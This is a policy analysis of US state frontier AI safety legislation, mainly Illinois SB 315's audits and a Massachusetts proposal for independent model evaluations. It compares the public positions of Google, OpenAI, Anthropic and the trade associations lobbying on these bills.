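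An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with its own redactions, and the law entitles the state only to the redacted version.

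A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. An unfavourable audit isn't a violation in itself, but a developer's failure to follow its own framework is, so an auditor who reports such a failure could give the attorney general most of the evidence needed for a case.

All three states let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts one only if it requires independent audits that are at least as strict as its own, or substantially equivalent. Latham & Watkins mentions a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. That review wouldn't qualify, and neither would the "voluntary" audits that Google's Kent Walker described that month, because neither is mandatory.

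### NetChoice and CCIA ask for a veto

NetChoice opposed the Illinois bill in written testimony to the House Executive Committee on 26 May (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Bos, the group's vice president of government affairs, argued that companies would face penalties unless they found "non-existent auditors" to carry out undefined audits. NetChoice wanted legislators to delete the audit clause, or at least to commission a study first and delay audits until the necessary standards and auditors existed.

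In the testimony, Bos criticised a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of "child safety risk" that included severe emotional distress. The law contains neither provision. Both were also absent from the definitions and the section on developers' safety duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen had filed a week before the testimony to replace the whole bill. Bos may have been working from an earlier draft or another bill.

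NetChoice left that passage out of its 2 June veto request to Pritzker, which concentrated on the audits (Bos, 2026). As an alternative, it proposed an "amendatory veto" that would remove only the audit clause. An Illinois governor can use this power to return a bill with specific changes for legislators to accept or reject. NetChoice did not endorse the rest of the bill, but a year earlier it had attacked New York's RAISE Act as a whole and offered no such alternative.

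CCIA's objections had narrowed too. Its veto request of 5 June, *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), objected only to the audits, though it asked Pritzker to reject the entire bill. Nine months earlier, CCIA had asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 53, which has most of the same duties as SB 315 but no audits. CCIA may have come to accept those duties once two large states had enacted them, or it may have picked the argument most likely to work.

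CCIA suggested that Illinois follow Virginia and Connecticut, which it said had chosen to study independent verification before requiring it. The Virginia study, as CCIA describes it, concerns organisations that would assess AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage. That is much harder than the auditor's job in Illinois, which is mainly to check whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require. Even if Virginia concluded that nobody could yet certify an AI system as safe, Illinois could still reasonably require these compliance checks.

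NetChoice's economic argument was weaker. Bos warned that startups would suffer most and that frontier development would move to other states. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and small companies, told legislators that the audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. But only a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue needs an audit, and leaving Illinois wouldn't help a company that still offered its models there.

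Kudon had a better point about the definition of a frontier developer, which he worried might cover smaller companies that adapt someone else's model. Those companies would not need an audit but could still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The 19 May amendment had addressed the reverse problem by stating that a model's original developer wasn't the "frontier developer" of a version that an unaffiliated company had modified. CalChamber's coalition had asked California for a similar rule in 2025. The final Illinois law omits that rule, and neither NetChoice nor CCIA objected to the omission in their veto requests.

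### Whether standards and auditors exist

NetChoice and CCIA were right that in June 2026 there were no generally accepted standards for auditing frontier AI safety and no system for licensing auditors. The Illinois law doesn't require any agency to create either. They had weaker grounds for claiming that nobody knew what the audits would assess, or that nobody could carry them out.

The law requires the auditor to assess whether the developer published a framework covering the ten required topics, reviewed it within the year, explained any material change within 30 days, and issued a transparency report with each new model. A competent auditor from another field could check most of these things without knowing how to test a model. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where the standards cover matters such as evidence and independence, and much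 of that should carry over.

Other parts of the audit require judgment. A developer has to comply with its own framework, and frameworks tend to include promises such as deploying a model only with adequate safeguards. An auditor can confirm that the company met and decided the safeguards were adequate, but may not be able to tell whether they were. The same section of the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it's hard to judge whether a statement is misleading without forming a view of the risk. TechNet's Ninia Linero therefore had some basis for complaining on 20 May that the audits would be too subjective.

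An earlier complaint, about who could be an auditor, was easier to fix. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in the original bill to stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. Edly-Allen's amendment added the rules on competence and independence. She filed it the day before Linero testified, so it can't have been a response to the testimony.

Latham & Watkins expected the law's requirements to significantly limit the pool of auditors in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. The firm advised its clients to start looking early and to consider cybersecurity auditors who could acquire the missing expertise. This supports the claim that qualified auditors are scarce, but not that they are "non-existent".

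The number of audits required is also small. The San Francisco Public Press named only five Bay Area companies covered by California's law, which has the same revenue threshold. Even with developers based elsewhere, Illinois would probably need at most about a dozen audits in the first year. A few capable firms would be enough, and MultiState pointed out that the 2028 start gave the field about a year and a half to prepare.

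Some of that preparation has happened since the veto requests. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Newsom signed two laws in September, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a registry of evaluators. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month supporting standards for independent evaluators. In November, New York announced a state-backed centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems and train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026).

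This evidence partly supports the associations. Two hundred specialists had asked for standards, which implies that good ones didn't already exist. California was still working out what counts as an adequate audit, and Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define one. Johnson also describes unsolved problems with conflicts of interest and with auditing a technology with so many uses.

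But waiting for standards before requiring audits could take a long time, because few firms will invest in a service that nobody has to buy. NetChoice listed "the industry itself" among those who hadn't developed standards, and some of its members could develop them. Jerry McNerney, the California senator who wrote the verification law, called on companies like Anthropic and Google to create standards committees. The first Illinois audits will probably be uneven, but that is a more convincing reason for the attorney general to be lenient at the start than for having no audits.

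### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, and Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that they had openly endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI told legislators that it wanted states to build a common national standard for the most capable models. Kudon cited the same goal in opposing the audits, complaining that three states were supposed to follow one framework and that Illinois was departing from it. He had a point, but OpenAI seems to have decided that one extra yearly audit was tolerable.

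Supporters thought the bill was modest. Scott Wisor of Secure AI told legislators that three leading developers had reported, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said that transparency, testing and audits should be seen as "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability".

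Capitol News Illinois doesn't mention Google in its account of the debate, and no letter or testimony from the company appears to be public. In its white paper of 25 June, after the bill had passed but before Pritzker signed it, Google accepted that developers could eventually have to get audits. That position is compatible with both CCIA's request to settle the standards first and support for the Illinois law, so it doesn't show which side Google was on.

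### Auditing a company and evaluating a model

The Massachusetts proposal includes a yearly compliance audit with wording very close to Illinois's. It adds a second check, which Ryan described as a first for an American state. Outside evaluators would examine a developer's models and judge how likely they are to contribute to a catastrophe, regardless of the developer's own framework.

An auditor checks whether a company followed a rule, while an evaluator tests what the model can do. Suppose a company's framework requires it to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and to add safeguards if the score exceeds a certain level. An auditor would check that the company ran the test, recorded the score and acted on it. An evaluator might run other tests, try to get around the safeguards, and conclude that the company's test was too easy. A developer with a weak framework could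 therefore pass every audit while selling a dangerous model, and a developer with a safe model could fail an audit because it published a document late.

OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He told Ryan that the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. An evaluation does take far more work, but a crash test may be a fairer comparison, because the evaluator mostly needs to find out how the model behaves, which the Illinois audit won't reveal.

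### What the Senate text requires

The evaluation rules were a late addition. Senator Rush proposed them in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), dated 23 July, when the Senate's economic development bill already required published safety frameworks. A Senate press release on Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* page lists the amendment among those adopted. Senators passed the $575.4 million bill just after midnight, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

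| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider judges | Compliance with the law's safety rules and the company's framework | Much the same | How dangerous the models are |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every 120 days |
| Earliest start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Access to the models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, including the most capable ones |
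| Who publishes the report | Developer | Developer | Evaluator |
| Qualifications | Basic rules in the law | Basic rules in the law | Attorney general to write standards |

Each evaluation must cover every type of catastrophic risk in the bill, taking the developer's safeguards into account. It must also assess how far the models can automate AI research, and whether this would increase the risks or make them harder to monitor.

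The evaluator would also review the developer's own "risk report", a new document that large developers would have to update at least every 180 days. The report must cover the models a company has released and any internal models that are materially more capable. It must contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. The evaluator must say whether it disagrees with any of the report's claims and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. The Illinois law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the redactions hide too much.

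News reports describe the evaluations as happening every four months, which matches the 120-day limit, but they could be more frequent. The text also requires developers to engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. Under a strict reading, a company that updated its report only every 180 days would need one evaluation soon after each report and another in between to stay within the 120-day limit, or about four a year. It could reduce that to three by updating its report every 120 days.

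Supporters haven't publicly explained why they chose 120 days, but it happens to match Wisor's statement in Illinois that model capabilities double every four months. That is a loose way to measure capability, but if it's even roughly right, models could be several times as capable at each yearly check as they were at the previous one.

The proposal does not include a release ban like those in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, and the state couldn't use the evaluators' findings to halt AI development. An evaluator who thought a model was dangerous would say so in a public report, which the developer would have to link to from its website, and the pressure on the developer would come from customers, investors and journalists.

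### The companies split

The Information reported on 3 September that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", and Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, wrote that the proposal would leave room for innovation. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project also supported the proposal, and Secure AI Project had written to the legislators negotiating the final text.

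Anthropic's support can be reconciled with its worry in 2024 that SB 1047 would let California enforce safety standards before anyone knew the best practices. Under the Massachusetts proposal, an evaluator's opinion wouldn't be binding, so the state could learn what good practice looks like without first having to define it. The proposal also fits Anthropic's argument for SB 53, that competition would otherwise tempt companies to cut corners.

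OpenAI's position was easier to document. It wrote to the negotiators and to Senator Barry Finegold on 18 and 19 August, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a summary of The Information's article. OpenAI asked Massachusetts to adopt something like the Illinois law and warned that "fragmented oversight" would be an "unhappy result". It later said that the federal government should handle independent assessments.

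OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators feared. Rush's amendment doesn't require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so a company could launch one the day after an evaluator left and have it assessed in the next round. The evaluations might still delay releases by taking up safety staff's time, particularly at a company with several models under evaluation at once.

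### Google's objection

Google's stated reason is publicly available only second-hand. According to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, which was summarizing reporting by The Information, the company objected that no testing standards exist yet, which would leave the results and compliance uncertain. The summary covers the objection in one sentence, so Google may well have given a fuller explanation, or other reasons, to The Information or to legislators.

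The objection is similar to the one NetChoice and CCIA made in Illinois, but it is considerably stronger in Massachusetts. An auditor can check whether a company published a document without a standard test for bioweapons knowledge, but an evaluator has to choose tests, and two evaluators could choose different ones and disagree about the same model. The Massachusetts bill requires the attorney general to write standards for evaluators' qualifications, but not for the tests they run.

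Developers may still be able to tell whether they comply, even when audit results are uncertain. Their main duties would be to hire an independent evaluator, provide access to their models and documents, and answer questions. Google could comply by doing all of this, even if the evaluator reached an alarming conclusion or one that Google thought wrong. Google might reasonably fear that a badly run test would lead to a frightening headline about Gemini, and that it would have no agreed testing method to cite in disputing the result. The law would at least require evaluators to describe their methods, and Google could publish a reply.

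The timing strengthens Google's complaint. The evaluations would begin on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to produce the plan that includes standards for evaluators. For most of the first year, developers would be hiring evaluators without knowing whether the state would later consider them qualified. Legislators could fix this by delaying the evaluations, as Illinois did when it moved its start date from 2027 to 2028. It isn't known whether Google asked for a delay or would have dropped its opposition in return for one.

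The independence rules create another practical problem, because an evaluator may not be financially dependent on the developer, but there are only a few large developers to work for, and each would buy several evaluations a year. The proposal tries to address this with public or pooled funding, if legislators provide the money, and otherwise lets developers pay market rates. Evaluators must disclose to the attorney general their funding and other recent work for the same company. Disclosure helps, but a small firm that earns half its income from Google would still find it hard to be blunt.

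Google's opposition is consistent with its white paper's proposal for an industry-funded standards body. That body would check developers before they release frontier models. Google's plan would be stricter in this respect than the Massachusetts bill, which would allow a model's release before any outsider had examined it. Google therefore seems to accept outside checks in principle, but it disagrees about who should set the standards and whether evaluations should start before those standards exist.

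Neither the national associations that lobbied in Illinois nor the Massachusetts business groups that Google funds appear to have published a letter on the Massachusetts evaluations. This is weak evidence that they didn't lobby on them, because the main negotiations have been among six legislators since July, and the known letters to those legislators became public because someone told a reporter.

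### The conference committee

The House had passed its own version of the economic development bill, without frontier AI rules, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, according to Mendelsohn. Governor Maura Healey hadn't included any in her original proposal either. The AI provisions therefore depend on the Senate's negotiators, who include Finegold, their sponsor. The other Senate negotiators are Michael Rodrigues and Peter Durant, and the House negotiators are Aaron Michlewitz, Carole Fiola and Michael Soter.

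In earlier years the bill would probably have died or passed by 31 July, when formal sessions used to end. New rules let legislators hold formal sessions after that date to vote on what a conference committee produces (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). The extra time has helped the proposal survive but has also given opponents longer to lobby against it.

On 17 November Michael Moran, the House majority leader, said he didn't expect legislators to finish all 13 bills then under negotiation (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). Twelve were left by 3 December, including this one. Michlewitz, who chairs the House's budget committee, also thought some might fail, while Rodrigues, his Senate counterpart, was optimistic.

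The negotiators could keep the evaluations, drop all the AI rules, or keep only the yearly audit, which would be close to what OpenAI requested. If the evaluation requirement survived unchanged, it would take effect almost immediately, because its start date is four days before the session ends. Any bill that hasn't reached Healey by 5 January 2027 expires, and its supporters would have to start again in the new session.

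## How far Google's position and its associations' positions differ

Google and the associations it funds don't appear to have taken opposite sides in public on any of the six frontier AI proposals. They differed most in how much they said, with the associations writing dozens of pages and Google apparently registering a formal position only once, on SB 1047. Google's silence on the others makes it hard to tell whether the associations went further than Google wanted or said openly what Google was saying in private.

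### The six proposals compared

The table covers four points for each proposal: whether Google and the associations supported it, what remedy they wanted, what they said about catastrophic risk, and which level of government they preferred. "Silent" means that no public statement on that proposal is known, which doesn't imply agreement. "Reportedly" marks positions known only from press reports. The table leaves out Google's 2026 white paper, which covers general policy and includes no position on any of the six proposals.

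| Proposal | Google: position and remedy | Associations: position and remedy | Google: risk; level of government | Associations: risk; level of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed unless amended | Opposed; asked for a veto | Silent; federal, second-hand | Some called the harms theoretical; mostly federal |
| Federal moratorium | Silent; reportedly lobbied for it | INCOMPAS, U.S. Chamber and TechNet supported it | Silent; federal, in an earlier filing | TechNet suggested sharing threat information; federal |
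| SB 53 | Silent; reportedly lobbied against it | Opposed, some unless amended; two of those Google funds asked for a veto | Silent; silent | Chamber of Progress called some misuse unrealistic; not a main argument |
| RAISE Act | Silent | Opposed; four asked for a veto | Silent; silent | NetChoice blamed criminals, not developers; NetChoice federal, Tech:NYC open to state rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Silent | Opposed; asked for a veto or no audits | Silent; silent | NetChoice called the terms vague; TechNet wanted national standards |
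| Massachusetts evaluations | Reportedly opposed | Silent | Silent; silent | Silent; silent |

Google's and the associations' positions are easiest to compare on SB 1047, because both went on record. They all opposed the bill as written, but Google registered as "oppose unless amended", while the associations asked for a veto even after legislators had amended the bill in August.

Chamber of Progress said the feared catastrophic scenarios had no basis in reality. The only sentence quoted from Google's letter is about California's business climate, so this report counts Google as silent on catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Google argued that state oversight could fragment regulation. CalChamber's coalition agreed, although it told Newsom that it could support a different Californian measure. The difference is therefore one of degree, since Google and the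 associations opposed the same bill but the associations pushed harder to defeat it.

### Direction, degree and tone

Google wrote in its white paper that it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", as well as transparency and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and associations that Google funds opposed all three bills. If Google supported any of these bills before it passed, Google and those associations took opposite positions. But Google didn't name a bill there, and it may have meant one in another state, or support that it gave in private or after a governor had signed.

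Audits are the clearest difference in degree. In its *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315*, NetChoice said the necessary standards, certifying bodies and methods "simply do not exist". Three weeks later, Google wrote in a white paper that "well-established professional audit organizations" could check every year whether a developer had followed its own framework, even before anyone had agreed on national benchmarks. Checking this is most of what an Illinois auditor has to do. Google's version would be gentler on companies, because they could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report, and the report would go confidentially to a regulator. Google may therefore have disliked the Illinois law, but its white paper weakens NetChoice's main argument against it.

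Some apparent differences mostly reflect when the statements were made. An association letter to Newsom in 2024 called the harms in SB 1047 entirely theoretical. In 2026 Google wrote that recent advances in cybersecurity and biology had highlighted the need for safeguards. AI models had improved enormously in between, and the associations had changed their arguments too. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objected that "unreasonable catastrophic risk" was undefined, a complaint about drafting that doesn't deny the danger.

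In 2024 the associations also argued that states should regulate uses of AI rather than models, and ABC News reported that Google agreed with them. By 2026 Google wanted almost the reverse, with a new regulator for frontier models and mostly existing law for everyday uses. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticised this division as an attempt to decide which harms deserve lawmakers' attention. Because Google's own position had changed so much, comparing its 2026 paper with the associations' 2024 letters would exaggerate how far Google and the associations differ.

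Google and the national associations both want the federal government to lead on AI regulation, and they differ mainly in tone. INCOMPAS openly defended a ten-year ban on state enforcement, while Google wrote more tactfully in 2026 about the federal government's unique role in national security.

### What a letter shows about a member

Trackers of company positions sometimes treat an association's letter as if each member had signed it, as the Future of Life Institute did with TechNet's opposition to SB 53. The Illinois bill offers a rough test of this approach. Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to TechNet, according to *The United States*, an article by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies. Anthropic is also a member. TechNet objected to the bill's audits, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Google and Meta did not immediately reply to requests for comment, according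 to Perlo (2026), *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*. TechNet's testimony therefore did not reflect the views of OpenAI or Anthropic, and whether it reflected those of Google or Meta can't be checked.

OpenAI's support for the bill probably extended to the audits, since it later recommended the Illinois law to Massachusetts. It also told Beecher Local (*AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*, 2026) that the three states' laws were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach". TechNet had complained about the lack of national standards, but OpenAI, one of its largest AI members, thought the states were already building something close to them.

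An association's letter is better evidence of a member's position if that member had the opportunity and a particular reason to shape it. LobbyMap's *Alphabet*, a profile last updated in the third quarter of 2024, reports that a Google executive sat on CalChamber's board. CalChamber was then leading the coalition against SB 1047. If Google influenced the coalition's letters, it most plausibly influenced the complaint about the bill's rules for cloud computing companies. But a board seat doesn't show that the executive read the letters.

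Google could also have publicly disowned a letter it disliked. In 2015, the World Resources Institute's *Who Is Speaking on Climate Policy for Your Company* named Google and Unilever among companies starting to distance themselves from associations that obstructed climate policy. Google doesn't appear to have done this on any frontier AI bill. It may have agreed with the letters, or thought a public dispute over one state bill wasn't worth the trouble.

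### Three explanations for a gap

An association might take only the positions its members share, in which case its letters would be moderate and it would stay silent when important members disagree. Massachusetts fits this well, because Anthropic supports the evaluations, Google and OpenAI oppose them, and no association letter on them has been found. TechNet's "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, also looks like a compromise. Illinois fits poorly, because TechNet criticised the audits even though two of the leading AI developers among its members supported the bill. TechNet has more than 100 members, so the others may have outnumbered those two, but very few of them would ever need an audit.

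Or an association might say what its members would rather not say themselves. If so, we would expect a company to be silent or mild in public while lobbying privately for the same outcome. This best explains the companies' conduct on the moratorium, since a lobbyist told Obsolete that the large companies wanted the ban but worried about looking greedy. It also fits SB 53, because Alphabet reportedly lobbied on the bill but took no public position. It doesn't explain Massachusetts, where Google's own objection is known and the associations have published nothing.

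The third possibility is that the associations' staff act largely on their own. If so, they would reuse arguments from other states, make mistakes that an expert member would have caught, and sometimes take positions that don't suit their funders. Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute, a public alternative to Google's cloud business. CCIA asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act over a clause that legislators had already deleted, and NetChoice's Illinois testimony attacked provisions that weren't in the law. Google's AI policy staff would probably have noticed both errors if they had checked the drafts. But a careless letter can still be useful to a member, so the errors are evidence of light supervision, not of disagreement.

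These explanations can all be true of the same association at different times. In *Competition and Political Organization* (2012), Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi compared lobbying on trade policy across American industries. They found that firms in competitive industries tended to lobby through a shared association, while firms in concentrated industries with more distinctive products tended to lobby individually.

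Frontier AI has only a few developers, so by this reasoning they should often lobby alone. They lobbied alone on audits and evaluations, which a company with a large safety team can afford more easily than a rival without one. But the moratorium would have freed every developer from state rules at once, so they had more reason to work through associations. The comparison with tariffs is loose because a tariff can protect a single product, while a safety law usually covers the whole industry.

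Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) suggests why a company might keep paying an association it disagrees with. He argued that large groups attract members mainly with benefits that only members receive, and that lobbying is a by-product. Chief sustainability officers gave Sustainable Views a similar explanation (*US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate*, 2024). They called the mismatch between their companies' and associations' climate positions potentially "devastating", but said that membership brought too many other benefits for companies to seriously challenge the associations. If so, Google's continued membership of TechNet or NetChoice is weak evidence of whether it shares their views on one bill.

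### How researchers measure the gap on climate policy

The most developed method for comparing companies with their associations comes from climate policy. InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank, runs the LobbyMap database and scores more than 250 associations by much the same method as companies, according to its *Industry Associations*. It grades each company on a grid whose rows are subjects, such as carbon taxes and renewable energy, and whose columns are sources, such as consultations with governments and statements by the chief executive. Some cells stay unscored. Alphabet, for example, has no score on emissions trading, so InfluenceMap doesn't treat its silence there as support or opposition.

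LobbyMap rates Alphabet's own advocacy (80 percent) as considerably closer to the goals of the Paris Agreement than that of its associations (61 percent), which include the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope. Alphabet scores only 24 percent for how actively it engages, so its favourable lobbying is also fairly limited.

An earlier study, InfluenceMap's *Big Tech quiet on climate policy* (2021), found the same quietness across the industry. It reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft devoted 4 percent of their reported federal lobbying in 2019 and 2020 to climate. The figure for five large oil companies was 38 percent, according to InfluenceMap's summary of the study. A former head of sustainability at Facebook, who had also worked at Google, wrote in Trellis' *Where was Big Tech on historic climate legislation* that the companies stayed silent on a major climate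 bill and let their associations attack it.

Whether researchers count association lobbying as the company's own can change the result. Euronews (2023) described an InfluenceMap study of 293 large companies that combined each company's lobbying with that of its associations. It found that nearly 60 percent of the companies with net-zero or similar targets were at risk of "net zero greenwash" because of their lobbying. Under the same method, Google would count as an opponent of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Scoring Google separately, as LobbyMap does, would leave nearly all of its cells for those bills blank.

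A numerical score for frontier AI would be misleading, because Google's half of the comparison would depend on one registered position, a few press reports and some general policy papers. Climate researchers can also use the Paris Agreement as a benchmark for lobbying, but nobody has agreed on what a good frontier AI law would contain. InfluenceMap campaigns for stronger climate policy, so even its choice of benchmark isn't neutral.

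The climate figures may also be a poor guide to how far Google and its associations differ on AI. The U.S. Chamber represents oil companies and heavy industry, whose interests on climate often conflict with Google's. CCIA and NetChoice represent technology companies, which have more in common on AI rules. If associations mostly take positions their members share, Google should be closer to CCIA and NetChoice on AI than it is to the Chamber on climate.

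### Chatbot bills as a contrast

Google has been much more outspoken about chatbots. In September 2026 NPR reported that the company had helped write state chatbot safety bills while seeking exemptions. These bills regulate how chatbots talk to people, especially children. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had reported in March that bills in six states closely resembled an Oregon law but added similar concessions to industry. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and did not answer Transformer's questions about its role in shaping them.

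In the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 Testimony* (2026), Google called the bill "thoughtful and effective" and said it would set a "responsibility floor" for the industry, but also asked for many changes. It wanted chatbots to remind users every three hours, instead of every hour, that they weren't talking to a human. It also wanted to delete a duty to prevent suicidal content, which it considered duplicative and not technically feasible, and to exclude AI built into other products, such as Google Maps and Google Docs.

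According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026), the committees made the first two changes and delayed the bill's main duties until July 2027. Google was the only witness in the published testimony to ask for the three-hour reminder or the deletion, so it very likely secured both. Google had also wanted to avoid anything that might let individuals sue, but the committees made violations an unfair or deceptive practice, as the state's consumer affairs department had asked.

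Three associations that Google funds criticised later versions of the bill. NetChoice opposed it on 18 March in *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition* (Bos, 2026), and a Google representative suggested changes at a hearing the same day. TechNet registered "concerns" in the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 HD1 Testimony* (2026), and CCIA opposed the bill on 1 April in its *Comments on HI SB 3001* (2026). The table compares their requests with those Google made in February and early March.

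| Organisation | Position | AI built into other products | Limits on targeted advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Support, with amendments | Exempt it | Allow adverts based on activity on a company's own sites |
| NetChoice | Oppose | Called the bill's definition too broad | Remove the limits |
| CCIA | Oppose | Restore an exemption | Not mentioned |
| TechNet | Concerns | Not mentioned | Keep data rules out of the bill |

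Google and its associations took opposite positions on SB 3001 but asked for some of the same things. CCIA wanted an exemption very close to the one Google had requested. Google's narrower definition of targeted advertising, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 SD1 Testimony* (2026), would have excluded adverts on Google's own services and given Google much of what NetChoice wanted. Google and CCIA differed substantially on age, as CCIA wanted the protections for minors to stop at 13, while Google supported protections for teenagers.

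Labels such as "support" and "oppose" are therefore less informative than the amendments each group requested. The associations' requests on SB 53 are public, but Google's aren't. Google may have wanted similar changes without wanting the bill to fail. Its position would then have been closer to its support for SB 3001 than to Chamber of Progress's request for a veto.

The product exemption also benefited some of Google's rivals. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told legislators that it would cover Gemini and Meta AI. He was right about Gemini inside Google Docs but probably not about the separate Gemini app, which isn't a feature of another product. The Young People's Alliance, a student-led group, pointed out that the exemption would also cover the chatbots inside Snapchat and Instagram, which arguably worried parents most.

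Hawaii only partly fits the theory that associations say what Google won't. NetChoice attacked the advertising limits more bluntly than Google did, which fits. But NetChoice and CCIA also opposed a bill that Google was publicly praising, which made it harder for Google to present the bill as a reasonable standard for the whole industry. A better explanation is that the associations' staff acted independently or that other members had different interests. NetChoice added a footnote that its views "do not necessarily represent the views of NetChoice members".

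The bill became law on 14 July, according to Civil Beat's *SB 3001*, after further changes that refocused it on "AI companions". Google's support may not have lasted that long. A later House committee report, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1269-26*, doesn't list the company among the bill's supporters. In Arizona, the governor vetoed the bill Google had backed, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

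Google told Hawaii's legislators that it had already adopted many of the safeguards the bill would require. It could have said much the same about SB 53 but stayed silent. Public pressure may explain the difference. One witness in Hawaii cited Reuters reports of a lawsuit against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide. The lawsuit was settled in January 2026, so Google had an obvious reason to be seen supporting child safety rules a month later. It has faced no comparable pressure over catastrophic risk.
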